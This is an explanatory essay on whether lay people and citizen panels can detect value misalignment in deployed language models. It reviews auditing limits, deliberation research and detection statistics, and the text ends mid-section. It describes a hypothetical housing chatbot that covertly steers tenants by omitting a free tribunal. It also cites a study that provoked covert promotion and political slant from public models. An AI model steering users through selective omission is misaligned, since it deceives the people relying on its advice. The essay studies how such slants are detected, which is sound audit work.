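# Can lay participants reliably detect value misalignment in deployed language models?

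## What it means to detect value misalignment

Value misalignment in a language model is a pattern of behaviour that departs from a stated standard of values. Engineers look for such patterns with automated tests and by examining the model's internal workings. It is much less clear whether lay participants can find them too. A lay participant has no professional expertise in AI or in the matter being judged, but may still know a great deal from experience. For example, a tenant who has disputed deposits with three landlords is a lay participant.

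Suppose a property-management company runs a free chatbot that answers questions about renting, in a city where a free tribunal settles disputes over deposits. The chatbot mentions the tribunal in 60% of its replies to landlords who ask about such a dispute, but in only 40% of its replies to tenants. The other replies to tenants suggest a polite letter to the landlord. Every reply is accurate and courteous, and no tenant has an obvious reason to complain about theirs.

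Detecting a problem here requires noticing that tenants hear about the tribunal less often than landlords do, and judging that the difference is wrong. The first is a factual question, which a person can get wrong and a count can settle. People who agree on the count may still disagree about whether it matters. A landlord, for example, might answer that most of these disputes end with a letter anyway. Someone who agrees that a housing adviser must not favour landlords may also read fifty transcripts without seeing that this chatbot does. So evidence that people are good at noticing such differences tells us little about whether they are good at judging them, or vice versa.

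### Why a deployed model is hard to inspect

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far, and writes by picking one word after another. It usually picks with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Developers fit the model to a very large body of text, then train it further so that its output reads as helpful replies. A model is deployed once the public can use it.

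The public sees only a small part of what shapes those answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, notes that users typically see only the conversation and may not know about instructions added by the business running the product. In the housing case, the tenant cannot tell whether the property company told the model not to mention the tribunal. Outside auditors often see little more. Many have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but do nothing else. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that firms resist giving more access because it could expose trade secrets and private data.

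A single reply is weak evidence because a model's outputs vary by chance. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) therefore argues for comparing whole distributions of answers. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) found similar variation in *Unknown Unknowns*, which tested three publicly available models. For each of ten kinds of covert influence, including undisclosed product promotion and political slant, they tried five prompts likely to draw it out. Every model produced at least one example of the behaviour they were looking for, but the behaviour was inconsistent between runs. Because they chose the prompts to provoke it, the result shows that such behaviour exists but not how often ordinary users encounter it.

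Some slants do not exist in any single conversation. The housing slant is a gap between the averages of two groups, and Goyal and colleagues point out that no one can estimate such a gap from one query. Estimating it takes more conversations than one might expect. Suppose an even-handed chatbot mentions the tribunal to half of the tenants and half of the landlords. If an auditor collects 25 conversations from each group, chance alone will produce a gap of 20 percentage points or more, in either direction, about one time in five. With 100 from each group, it will do so less than one time in a hundred.

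Goyal and colleagues varied how much of a model's internals an auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make and how much computing power the auditor had. For estimating gaps between groups, queries and computing power mattered more than seeing the internals. This is somewhat encouraging for people outside the companies, because the public can ask a model more questions. But the study used small classification programs, so the result may not fully apply to chatbots, and access to the internals mattered more for detecting lies and manipulated evidence.

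The model may also change while people are studying it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company shortened the time one ChatGPT model spent reasoning at two settings and mistakenly lowered a third setting, which it restored on 4 February. A group that gathered half its transcripts in December and half in January would have studied two different systems under one name.

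### Three reference standards

Behaviour is misaligned only relative to some standard. Three standards are in use, and the same transcript can count as misaligned under one but not another.

One possible standard is the developer's published rules. Under the heading "Don't have an agenda", OpenAI forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. A second rule makes an objective point of view the default. If the housing slant arose during training without anyone asking for it, it clearly conflicts with these rules. But OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models override the objectivity default. It gives the example of a business that instructs the model to argue against affirmative action, and adds that the end user may not know about the instruction. A property company that told the model to recommend a letter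 first would probably be within the rules too. OpenAI does set limits on such instructions. Its usage policies prohibit some intentional deception, and in ChatGPT itself it rules out outside customisation that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets similar rules for Anthropic's models. A business may restrict what the model discusses if the instruction plausibly has a legitimate commercial reason. Businesses get less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows, and they cannot remove certain user entitlements. Reasonable readers could disagree about whether these rules allow a model to stay silent about a free tribunal.

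The same reply can comply with the developer's rules or break them, depending on an instruction that lay participants cannot see in the transcript. In such cases, even a careful reader cannot tell from the transcript alone whether the reply complies.

Published rules are still useful. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", but concedes that its production models do not yet fully match the target. The rules quoted here date from October 2025, and OpenAI has revised them at least twice since then, so anyone auditing a model against them has to name the version.

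Another standard is a community's considered judgement, the view its members hold after balanced information and discussion. A panel of tenants, landlords and other residents who heard from the tribunal's staff and from both sides might well conclude that anything offering housing advice in their city must always mention the tribunal. The instructed slant would then fail by this standard, even though it passes the developer's rules. Conversely, a chatbot that urged every tenant to contest every deduction, without being instructed to, would depart from OpenAI's default of objectivity, but the same panel might approve of it because landlords start with the advantage.

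Users mostly have first reactions to a model's replies, which differ from considered judgements. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked 12 people who use language models in their research to keep diaries of moments when a reply did not quite fit the situation, and then discussed the entries with them in workshops. The participants experienced misalignment less as a breach of ethics than as an unexpected response, a failed task or a social misstep. They could name the values at stake, such as research integrity, when they had time to do so in the workshops. The sample was small and came through the researchers' own academic contacts, and the diary's definition of misalignment was broad enough to include ordinary errors. Still, the study suggests that people may notice something wrong well before they can say which value it violates, and that a complaint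 form asking about "ethical violations" would miss much of what they notice.

The remaining standard is a slant that researchers have planted in a model. As Srivastav and colleagues observe, natural conversations lack reliable right answers. A researcher who planted a behaviour, however, knows which replies contain it, so experiments with planted slants cleanly measure whether participants notice them. These experiments do not measure whether participants can judge a slant to be misaligned, since a researcher can plant a preference for one of two equally good complaint forms, and a participant who spots it has detected something that no community would mind.

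### Mini-publics

Considered judgement needs an institution to produce it, usually a mini-public. This is a group of ordinary people who learn about a question, discuss it and give a judgement. Organisers normally choose members by stratified lottery, a random draw that keeps the group's mix of age, sex and similar traits close to the population's. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė compared 289 cases that public authorities had commissioned, using data that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, had collected up to 2019. Three of the forms she describes matter most here.

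A citizens' jury brings together 34 people on average for about four days, often spread over several weeks, to write joint recommendations. A citizens' assembly does the same with about 90 people over nearly 19 days, spread across most of a year, though that average rests on only six cases. In both, facilitators run the discussion and share out speaking time. In a deliberative poll, about 226 people meet for a day and a half. The organisers survey them before and after to measure how individual opinions changed, and the participants don't write a joint text. A process's name doesn't reliably show which type it is. The OECD classified five processes that called themselves citizens' assemblies as juries because of how they worked.

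OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, the source of that comparison, recommends such processes for "values-based dilemmas", problems with trade-offs and long-term issues, all of which involve judging. Nobody designed citizens' juries to detect a 20-point gap in a set of transcripts, and a good record on abortion law or city budgets is no evidence that they could.

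### Measuring detection

Reliability and validity are easily confused. A judgement is reliable if the same people, or a similar panel, would give it again, and valid if it measures what its organisers say it measures. Suppose two panels both flag every reply about housing that sounds curt. Their judgement is reliable because they agree perfectly, but it is not valid if the organisers present it as a finding about bias towards landlords, because the panels have measured tone.

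For noticing, there is a standard way to keep score. The hit rate is the share of truly misaligned cases that participants flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that they flag. The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point with that proportion of the area under the bell curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84 per cent lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

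In the model behind the formula, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) lays out, an observer gets some amount of evidence from each case and flags the case when the evidence passes a threshold. The index d′ is the distance between the typical evidence in misaligned cases and in sound ones, in units of their spread. The placement of the threshold is separate from d′ and reflects how ready the observer is to flag a case.

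In the housing chatbot example, researchers prepare 40 bundles of 25 replies each to tenants. Half of the bundles come from the slanted version and half from an even-handed one. Three people say which bundles look slanted.

| Participant | Slanted bundles flagged (of 20) | Sound bundles flagged (of 20) | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 | 18 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0 |
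| Ben | 14 | 4 | 0.52 | −0.84 | 1.4 |
| Carla | 8 | 1 | −0.25 | −1.64 | 1.4 |

Ana has the highest hit rate, 90 per cent, but only because she flags almost everything. Someone who answered "slanted" at random nine times in ten would do as well. Carla catches fewer than half of the slanted bundles, yet she distinguishes them from the others as well as Ben does, because she needs more evidence before calling a bundle slanted. A study that published only hit rates would rank Ana first and Carla well behind Ben. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) says that a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion", and proposes mixing in items that are true but surprising. In a housing test, such an item could be a correct reply telling a tenant that the landlord is entitled to keep the money.

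The same problem arises when researchers test whether training helps. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), analysts saw 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones during training. Their accuracy rose afterwards, but the imbalance could have taught them simply to answer "AI" more often, so the researchers computed d′ and the threshold separately. Anyone who briefs a panel on the dangers of biased chatbots and then counts the responses it flags should do the same.

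Rates from small tests need a correction. If Ben had flagged all 20 slanted bundles, his hit rate would be 1 and z would be infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of cases, which gives a hit rate of 20.5/21, or 0.976, and a z of about 2. The same correction applies to false alarms.

d′ also depends on whether a case is a single reply or a bundle of replies. With single replies, the best people can do is flag each one that leaves out the tribunal. This flags 60 per cent of the slanted version's replies and 40 per cent of the even-handed version's, for a d′ of about 0.5. In a bundle of 25, the slanted version leaves the tribunal out 15 times on average and the even-handed version 10 times, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so someone who counts carefully can reach a d′ of about 2. A low score on single replies may therefore be due more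 to the material than to the participants' ability.

The measure d′ does not account for how rare misaligned cases are in real use, and precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly misaligned, depends on that rarity. Calculating d′ also requires an answer key. Researchers have one when they plant the slant themselves. When the standard is a set of published rules, only someone who can see the hidden instructions has a key. When the standard is a community's considered judgement, the panel's verdict is the key, so researchers can score individual users against it, but scoring the panel against it would be circular. To test the panel, they can convene a second one from the same community and see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

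## Studies of how deliberation changes people's judgement

Comparing a chatbot with a community's considered judgement makes sense only if deliberation improves on the opinions people arrived with. Researchers have studied whether it does for about three decades, mostly with questions about immigration, energy or roads. Much of their evidence comes from deliberative polls, which also serve as experiments.

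### How a deliberative poll works

The organisers first survey a random sample of the public, before anyone has seen any material. They write a briefing booklet with arguments for and against each proposal, and an advisory committee whose members disagree about the topic checks the booklet for balance. The organisers then bring the sample together, usually for a long weekend, and randomly assign people to small groups. Trained moderators lead the discussions without sharing their own views, and each group agrees on questions for a panel of competing experts. At the end, everyone fills in the original questionnaire again. Where possible, a control group fills it in both times without reading the booklet or joining a discussion.

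Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) give the reasons for this design in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* Participants answer confidentially and never vote by show of hands, so they gain little by going along with the crowd. The control group shows how much opinions would have changed without deliberation, either because of the news or because answering a survey once makes people think.

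Participants both read and talk, so the basic design cannot separate the effects of reading from those of discussion. Fishkin and colleagues point to earlier polls, including one in Tanzania, in which people who received only the information barely changed their opinions.

### America in One Room

In September 2019 the organisers of America in One Room brought 526 registered voters to Dallas to discuss 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The control group had 844 people. Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

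Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On these, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans started at opposite ends of the scale, and most other members of each party leaned the same way as their hardliners. After the weekend the two parties' averages were closer together on 22 of the 26. On 20, the parties came significantly closer than in the control group or ended up on the same side. Some of the averages were:

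| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Keep protection for people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
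| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

In every row, both parties moved in the same direction, so the gaps that narrowed did so because one party moved further than the other. Either a good argument or a slanted briefing could produce this pattern. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants moved to the left on average in four of the five areas and to the right on the economy, which makes a simple political slant less likely.

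The participants who had started at 0 or 10 became more moderate on all 26 proposals. Some of this was to be expected, since someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards, but on every proposal they moved significantly more than the control group, which had the same limit. On a thermometer scale of warmth towards the other party, Democrats' ratings of Republicans also rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' ratings of Democrats from 20 to 35, while the control group's hardly moved.

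The control group is a good but imperfect comparison, because its members did not have to agree to spend a weekend in Dallas discussing politics. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, 2,741 people in the treatment group completed the first survey, and the organisers drew the 526 participants from those willing to attend. People willing to attend may also be more willing to change their minds, so the shifts could be larger than deliberation would produce in a typical voter.

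The organisers surveyed both groups again ten months later and found that participants had moved a long way back towards their original positions on policy. Compared with the control group, the event had almost no lasting effect on their policy opinions. The groups did differ in voting intentions a year after the event, when participants preferred Biden to Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group.

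The organisers argue that the reversion does not undermine the poll's purpose, which is to learn what the public thinks when the issues are fresh and people have engaged with both sides. That seems right for a one-off recommendation, but the reversion matters more when the judgement is used as a lasting standard. A city that held a housing chatbot to its panel's judgement for two years might be enforcing a view that the panel's members no longer held.

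### Measuring improvement without a right answer

A change of opinion may not be an improvement. Questions such as how many refugees the United States should admit have no known correct answer, so researchers have looked for other signs that judgement has improved.

The simplest measure is knowledge. Organisers ask factual questions before and after deliberation and count how many more people answer correctly. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab publishes knowledge gains for America in One Room alongside the opinion results. These questions have right answers, but they test only facts. Someone can learn exactly how the asylum system works and be no closer to knowing how generous it should be. The questions also cover only the facts that the organisers thought worth asking about.

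Another approach is to grade the conversation. Steenbergen and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, introduced the Discourse Quality Index, for which coders score what people say for features such as whether they justify their positions and show respect. Bächtiger, who helped to create the index, notes with Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) that it does not measure how good the arguments are or whether the speakers are sincere. Bächtiger and Lindell, in *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites*, also observe that researchers have not established which scores count as high or low.

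### The Deliberative Reason Index

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, look at whether people's preferences fit their reasons across the whole group, and ignore the conversation itself. Any two members of a panel should agree on what to do about an issue about as much as they agree in how they see it. The Deliberative Reason Index measures how closely a group matches this pattern.

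One case is a citizens' jury of 12 people in Queensland, Australia, which considered the future of a rough track through the Daintree rainforest.

1. Before and after deliberation, each juror privately sorts a few dozen statements from "most agree" to "most disagree". These are the considerations, such as "The most important use of the Bloomfield Track is for tourism." Each juror also ranks the options, which here ran from surfacing the road to closing it. These are the preferences.
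2. For every pair of jurors, the researchers compute two correlations. One measures how similarly the pair sorted the statements, and the other how similarly they ranked the options. Both run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Twelve jurors make 66 pairs.
3. They plot each pair as a point, with agreement on considerations (*x*) along the bottom and agreement on preferences (*y*) up the side. A pair whose two correlations are equal falls on the diagonal. The distance of any other pair from the diagonal is

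$$d = \frac{|x - y|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

4. They combine the distances for each juror, then combine the jurors' scores into one for the group. Perfect consistency scores 1, and the scatter that chance would produce scores about 0.

Suppose Dev and Erin have a correlation of 0.6 on both considerations and preferences, so their distance from the diagonal is 0. Dev and Farid have a correlation of −0.2 on both. They disagree about the issue and about what to do, but their distance is also 0, because agreement does not in itself raise the index. Erin and Farid have a correlation of 0.5 on considerations but −0.2 on preferences, which puts them 0.49 from the diagonal. They see the issue in similar ways but want different things, which lowers the group's score.

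Like Erin and Farid, the Queensland jury's members at first largely agreed on the considerations but not on the options, and the group scored −0.07. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this on misleading claims by campaigners on both sides, which had turned the track into a symbol. After deliberation, the group scored 0.49. Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums the researchers analysed. In a Swedish study, both deliberating groups improved, but the control group did not.

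The opening stage made the biggest difference. Panels that began by working out their own discussion rules gained more, especially on complicated issues, than panels whose organisers gave them rules or skipped this stage.

The index also seems to measure something that conversation scores miss. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) analysed 1,980 discussions among groups of five language models on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The discussions were comparable to human ones in procedural quality, but the models' preferences and considerations became only slightly more consistent with each other. A group can apparently sound deliberative even when its members barely change how they connect reasons to conclusions.

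Niemeyer and colleagues anticipate some of the criticisms made of the index. One is that conformity could raise the score if members drifted towards agreement on both considerations and preferences. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that members answer in private, and that pairs who kept disagreeing about both also moved towards the diagonal. Another is that experts could give the panel a ready-made way of connecting reasons to options. Niemeyer and colleagues consider this unlikely when a panel hears from several sides, and found no sign of it in their data. They accept that information alone can raise the score somewhat, and that its effect is hard to separate from that of discussion.

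Other problems seem harder to answer. The researchers choose the statements, so the scores cannot reflect a consideration they leave out, however much it mattered in the discussion. Because each topic needs its own statements, scores from different topics are not strictly comparable. The analysis also covers only 387 of the 722 forum participants, and those who completed the surveys may have been more engaged than the rest.

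The index can also give a low score to sensible agreement. For example, a tenant might want the housing chatbot to mention the tribunal because landlords have more power, while a landlord might want the same because tribunals settle disputes faster than angry letters. The pair would fall away from the diagonal because they share a preference but not their reasons, even though a city council would probably welcome their agreement.

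### Which mini-publics gain most

Veri and Niemeyer (2025), in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, added three Swiss panels to the original 19 and compared all 22, with 427 participants. Scores on the index rose by an average of 0.89 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant after deliberation would outscore about 81% of participants before it. Fourteen panels improved significantly, five improved by amounts that chance could explain, two declined slightly, and one declined significantly.

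To explain the differences, they looked for combinations of conditions that went with large or small gains, instead of estimating the effect of each condition separately. Two combinations went with large gains. In one, lay participants with real influence over a decision dealt with a fairly simple issue, such as a local bridge. In the other, lay participants with little direct influence began with group-building, met for about three days or more, and did not vote. This partly explains why longer panels did no better in the 2023 analysis, since extra days seem to help only when the group has first learned to work together.

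Weak or negative results were associated with short panels that held a vote and did little group-building, and with panels of stakeholders (people with a direct interest in the outcome) who had real influence.

The result about stakeholders matters for audits of housing chatbots, because tenants and landlords are stakeholders. But only two of the 22 panels consisted of stakeholders. In one, members of support groups for people with genetic conditions discussed a store of biological samples. In the other, landowners and government agencies discussed forests. Excluding tenants from a housing panel on this evidence would be a mistake. The evidence against voting is also hard to interpret. As Veri and Niemeyer acknowledge, no panel in the sample combined voting with group-building, so the harm could come from the vote or from the lack of group-building.

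### What happens to disagreement

Psychologists have long found that discussion can push groups to extremes, which seems to contradict the results from Dallas. *Deliberation and polarization* (Caluwaerts et al., 2023) reviewed 80 studies of the question, ranging from short classroom discussions to assemblies lasting several weekends. Polarisation increased in 29 and decreased in 31. The rest found no effect or a mixed one.

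The results depended heavily on the researchers' field. Discussion reduced polarisation in 59% of the political science studies but in only 16% of those from social psychology. The reviewers suggest that researchers may publish what their field expects to find, or that the two fields may be studying different things, since psychologists often give small groups a brief task without the preparation that a mini-public gets. The make-up of the groups gives some support to the second explanation. Polarisation fell in 55% of the studies with deliberately mixed groups and rose in 64% of those with like-minded groups, though there were only 11 studies of the like-minded kind. Studies with a facilitator also found less polarisation.

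This is a tally of studies, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one, and the conditions overlap too much to show which of them matters. In 71 of the 80 studies, researchers also measured the effect straight after the discussion, which is a reason for caution given the reversion seen in America in One Room.

Even a correct measure of polarisation can leave out much of how individual views changed. Suppose everyone in a group moves halfway towards the average. Disagreement shrinks, but the most sceptical person is still the most sceptical. In another group, disagreement shrinks by the same amount because some sceptics became supporters and some supporters became sceptics. Members of the second group seem more likely to have reconsidered the question.

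Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measured this reshuffling, which they call opinion mixing. They used Kendall's τ (tau), which compares every pair of participants and checks whether the one who gave the higher rating before deliberation still does so afterwards:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If everyone keeps their place, τ is 1. More mixing makes it lower.

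The data came from two online deliberative polls run with Meta. The 2022 poll, on online harm in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, and the 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529. Both had large control groups. Opinions mixed more among participants than among controls on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023.

The pattern is very consistent, but the effect is small. In 2022 the median τ was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls, which means that about 38% of participants' pairs swapped order, against 35% of controls'. Most of the reshuffling happened without deliberation, because people do not give the same answers twice. People who filled in the second survey at random would also produce a low τ, so a low τ is not in itself a sign of good judgement.

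The controls' views converged slightly on almost every question, while the participants' views converged on some and diverged on others. In 2022, disagreement among participants grew on 28 of the 71 questions. Deliberation may therefore not produce consensus, and a panel that ends up more divided than it began has not necessarily failed.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues also studied what moves opinions, using a third poll with 617 participants in 116 groups. A language model rated each of 6,232 statements on its support for the proposal, the quality of its justification and its novelty. Groups that voiced more support moved further towards the proposal, and the link was stronger where speakers gave better justifications. Novelty made no detectable difference. Even people who had stayed silent on a proposal tended to move with their group. These results are consistent with reasons persuading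 people, but the third poll had no control group, and people who were already changing their minds may have voiced the views they were moving towards.

### Whether people notice that they have changed

Two experimental mini-publics in south-western Finland suggest that asking people whether deliberation changed their minds does not work well, although it would be an easier way to find out. In 2006, 135 people spent a day discussing nuclear power, and in 2012, 207 people spent two days discussing immigration. Each time, participants answered a set of questions about the topic before and after the discussion, and then said whether their position had changed.

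About one in five participants agreed that their views had changed, but these were often not the people whose answers had changed. Participants who had switched sides on more questions were somewhat more likely to report a change, with correlations of about 0.2. In the nuclear panel, this weak correlation disappeared when it was calculated differently. Participants who had become more extreme were less likely than others to report a change.

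Some of this mismatch may come from the question, since someone who goes from mild to strong opposition to a power station could reasonably say that their position is the same. Some of it is also noise, because people's answers shift between surveys for no particular reason, and they can't be expected to notice. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on exit questionnaires. An organiser who wants to know how discussion changed panel members' views needs to survey them before it starts.

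### Consistent but mistaken

All of these measures can improve while a panel gets something wrong. Suppose an expert mistakenly tells a panel on the housing chatbot that the tribunal takes nine months to reach a decision, when it usually takes six weeks. Members might well conclude that the chatbot is right to suggest a polite letter instead. The two surveys would record a large shift, and a control group that never heard the expert would not change its views. The discussion could be courteous and full of reasons. The Deliberative Reason Index could also rise, because members would now share a belief about delays and rank the options accordingly. A knowledge quiz would catch the error only if the organisers happened to ask about waiting times and knew the correct answer.

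With a good control group, these designs can show that deliberation changed people's opinions, and the index can show that preferences came to fit reasons more closely. Neither can show that the new judgement is correct. This may be tolerable for a question of values. If a city wants to know what its residents think a housing adviser owes to tenants, a well-run panel's verdict is about as good an answer as it can get. But whether the chatbot treats tenants and landlords differently is a question of fact, and a panel could reason well together and still get it wrong.

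## Group judgement tested against known answers and repeated panels

When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether groups get it right more often than individuals do. Otherwise, they can ask several groups the same question and see whether the answers match. Some mathematics helps in interpreting both kinds of study, because adding up votes can make a group more accurate even if its members learn nothing from each other.

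### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member is right with the same probability *p*, and one member's mistakes have no connection with another's. If *p* is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single member, and larger groups do better. If *p* is below one half, the majority does worse than a single member, and larger groups do worse still. For an odd number of members *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

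$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* members are right, and the sum covers every case in which they form a majority.

| Members | Majority right if each member is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each member is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 25 | 69% | 31% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |

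A majority vote among 25 residents would be moderately accurate even if each could tell a slanted set of chatbot replies from an even-handed one only slightly better than chance. But if a common misconception meant that each resident was right slightly less than half the time, the vote would be less accurate than a single resident.

Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that theorems of this kind assume one alternative is objectively correct. There is a correct answer to whether the housing chatbot mentions the tribunal less often to tenants, but there may not be one to whether it should mention the tribunal every time. If there isn't, the theorem gives no reason to trust the majority on the second question.

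### Shared mistakes

Independence is hard to achieve. Suppose the 25 residents all judge by tone, because none of them thinks of counting how often the tribunal comes up. Tone points to the right answer in half of the bundles, where each resident is right 80% of the time, and to the wrong answer in the other half, where each is right 30% of the time. Each resident is therefore right 55% of the time overall. The majority is almost always right about the first half but right only about 2% of the time about the second, so it is right 51% of the time overall. Voting has removed most of each resident's small advantage over chance, and adding more residents would only bring the figure closer to 50%.

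Shared errors also limit what averaging can do. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of *c*, the average of *n* ratings is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,c}$$

With a correlation of just 0.1, 25 raters are worth about 7 independent raters, and no number of them is worth more than 10.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that independence and competence are in tension. For example, a briefing may make every member of a panel more competent but also expose them all to the same mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, but defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable. That claim doesn't hold for the residents who judge by tone, because misleading bundles are as common as helpful ones.

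### The reliability of an average

When people give ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much averaging improves reliability. Let *r* be the typical correlation between two people's ratings of the same set of cases. The average of *k* people's ratings then has a reliability of

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If residents rate a set of chatbot replies for fairness and the correlation between any two residents is only 0.10, the Spearman-Brown formula gives an expected correlation of 2.5/3.4, or about 0.74, between the average ratings of two separate panels of 25. A correlation of 0.9 would take panels of 81. Weak agreement between individuals is therefore not a good reason to dismiss a panel, provided its members rate separately and the organisers use the average.

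A shared dislike of curt replies would also raise *r*, so a reliable average can still be invalid. The formula predicts only how stable the average is. If the tenants on a panel rate a reply 2 and the landlords rate it 8, the average can be a stable 5 even though nobody gave that rating.

### Groups that try to detect lies

Lie detection is a hard test for groups because most people are barely better at it than chance. In 2015 Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley of the University of Chicago compared individuals with groups of three in four experiments. Participants typically watched ten clips of people who were lying or telling the truth. Groups that discussed the clips detected lies up to 62% of the time, while individuals averaged no more than 54%, according to Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport*. One experiment used a British game show in which contestants could win as much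 as £100,000 by judging whether others were lying, according to Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying*.

If three people are each right 54% of the time and make independent mistakes, Condorcet's formula gives their majority 56%. This suggests that the groups did more than add up votes. Klein and Epley also concluded this, and attributed the groups' advantage to the discussion itself. Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village* explains that a crowd can pool its members' estimates, but people who talk can also pool the information behind them. For example, one person may have noticed a contradiction that the other two missed.

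Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, in *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, note that Klein and Epley's groups were better than individuals at recognising lies but no better at recognising truths. The groups' hit rate rose without a matching rise in false alarms, so d′ improved, and the difference was not simply due to groups being readier to call people liars.

Other results are less encouraging. Hamlin and colleagues cite two studies that found no group advantage, one with pairs and one with groups of three to six, though the second used only two speakers. In their own experiment, 250 people judged whether 16 short accounts of holidays were true, half of which were invented. Most participants then saw the judgements and reasons of 1, 5, 9 or 13 other people before answering again, while a control group saw a neutral summary of the story. Across all conditions,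 accuracy rose from 64.6% to 66.6%. The difference in improvement between the controls and participants who saw one other person's answer was just short of statistical significance, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the story twice.

Seeing more people's answers made no significant difference either. This is surprising, because about 70% of the answers shown were correct. If 13 advisers were each right 70% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 94% of the time. Either the advisers tended to be wrong about the same stories, or participants gave their advice little weight. Either would be a problem for a panel that reads transcripts together.

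### Groups that try to spot machine-written text

Uchendu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Does Human Collaboration Enhance the Accuracy of Identifying LLM-Generated Deepfake Texts?*, cut 50 news articles to three paragraphs and replaced one paragraph of each with text from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Participants had to find the replacement, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Collaboration raised accuracy by 6.36 percentage points among people from an online marketplace for small tasks, and by 12.76 points among freelancers with a degree in English or a related field.

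Experts gained more from working together, but they talked live while the others collaborated without meeting, so the larger gain could come from the live conversation, the expertise, or both. Participants found lack of coherence and consistency to be the strongest signs of machine writing. These faults are well suited to discussion because readers can point to them on the page, which they can't do with the housing chatbot's slant.

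In a follow-up study, *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 49 freelancers work live, judging 14 articles alone and then discussing the same articles in groups of two or three. Some of the articles contained paragraphs from the more capable GPT-3.5. Half of the 20 groups had a chatbot that asked probing questions without hinting at the answer. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 54.8% in the groups without the chatbot and from 48.9% to 57.4% in the groups with it. The final scores did not differ significantly, although the chatbot made participation more even and drew out more reasoning.

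Everyone in the follow-up saw the articles twice, and nobody did the second round alone. Given Hamlin and colleagues' result, discussion may not account for the whole gain of about nine points. Accuracy was also modest. Even after discussion, the groups missed more than 40% of the machine-written paragraphs, which came from models that are now years out of date.

### Crowds and professional fact-checkers

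A crowd can also pool judgements without discussion. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) obtained 207 articles from Facebook, whose software had flagged them as likely to be misleading, widely shared or about civic or health matters. 1,128 Americans without special training each rated the headline and opening lines of 20 articles, and half of them also saw the publisher's name. Three professional fact-checkers separately researched every article.

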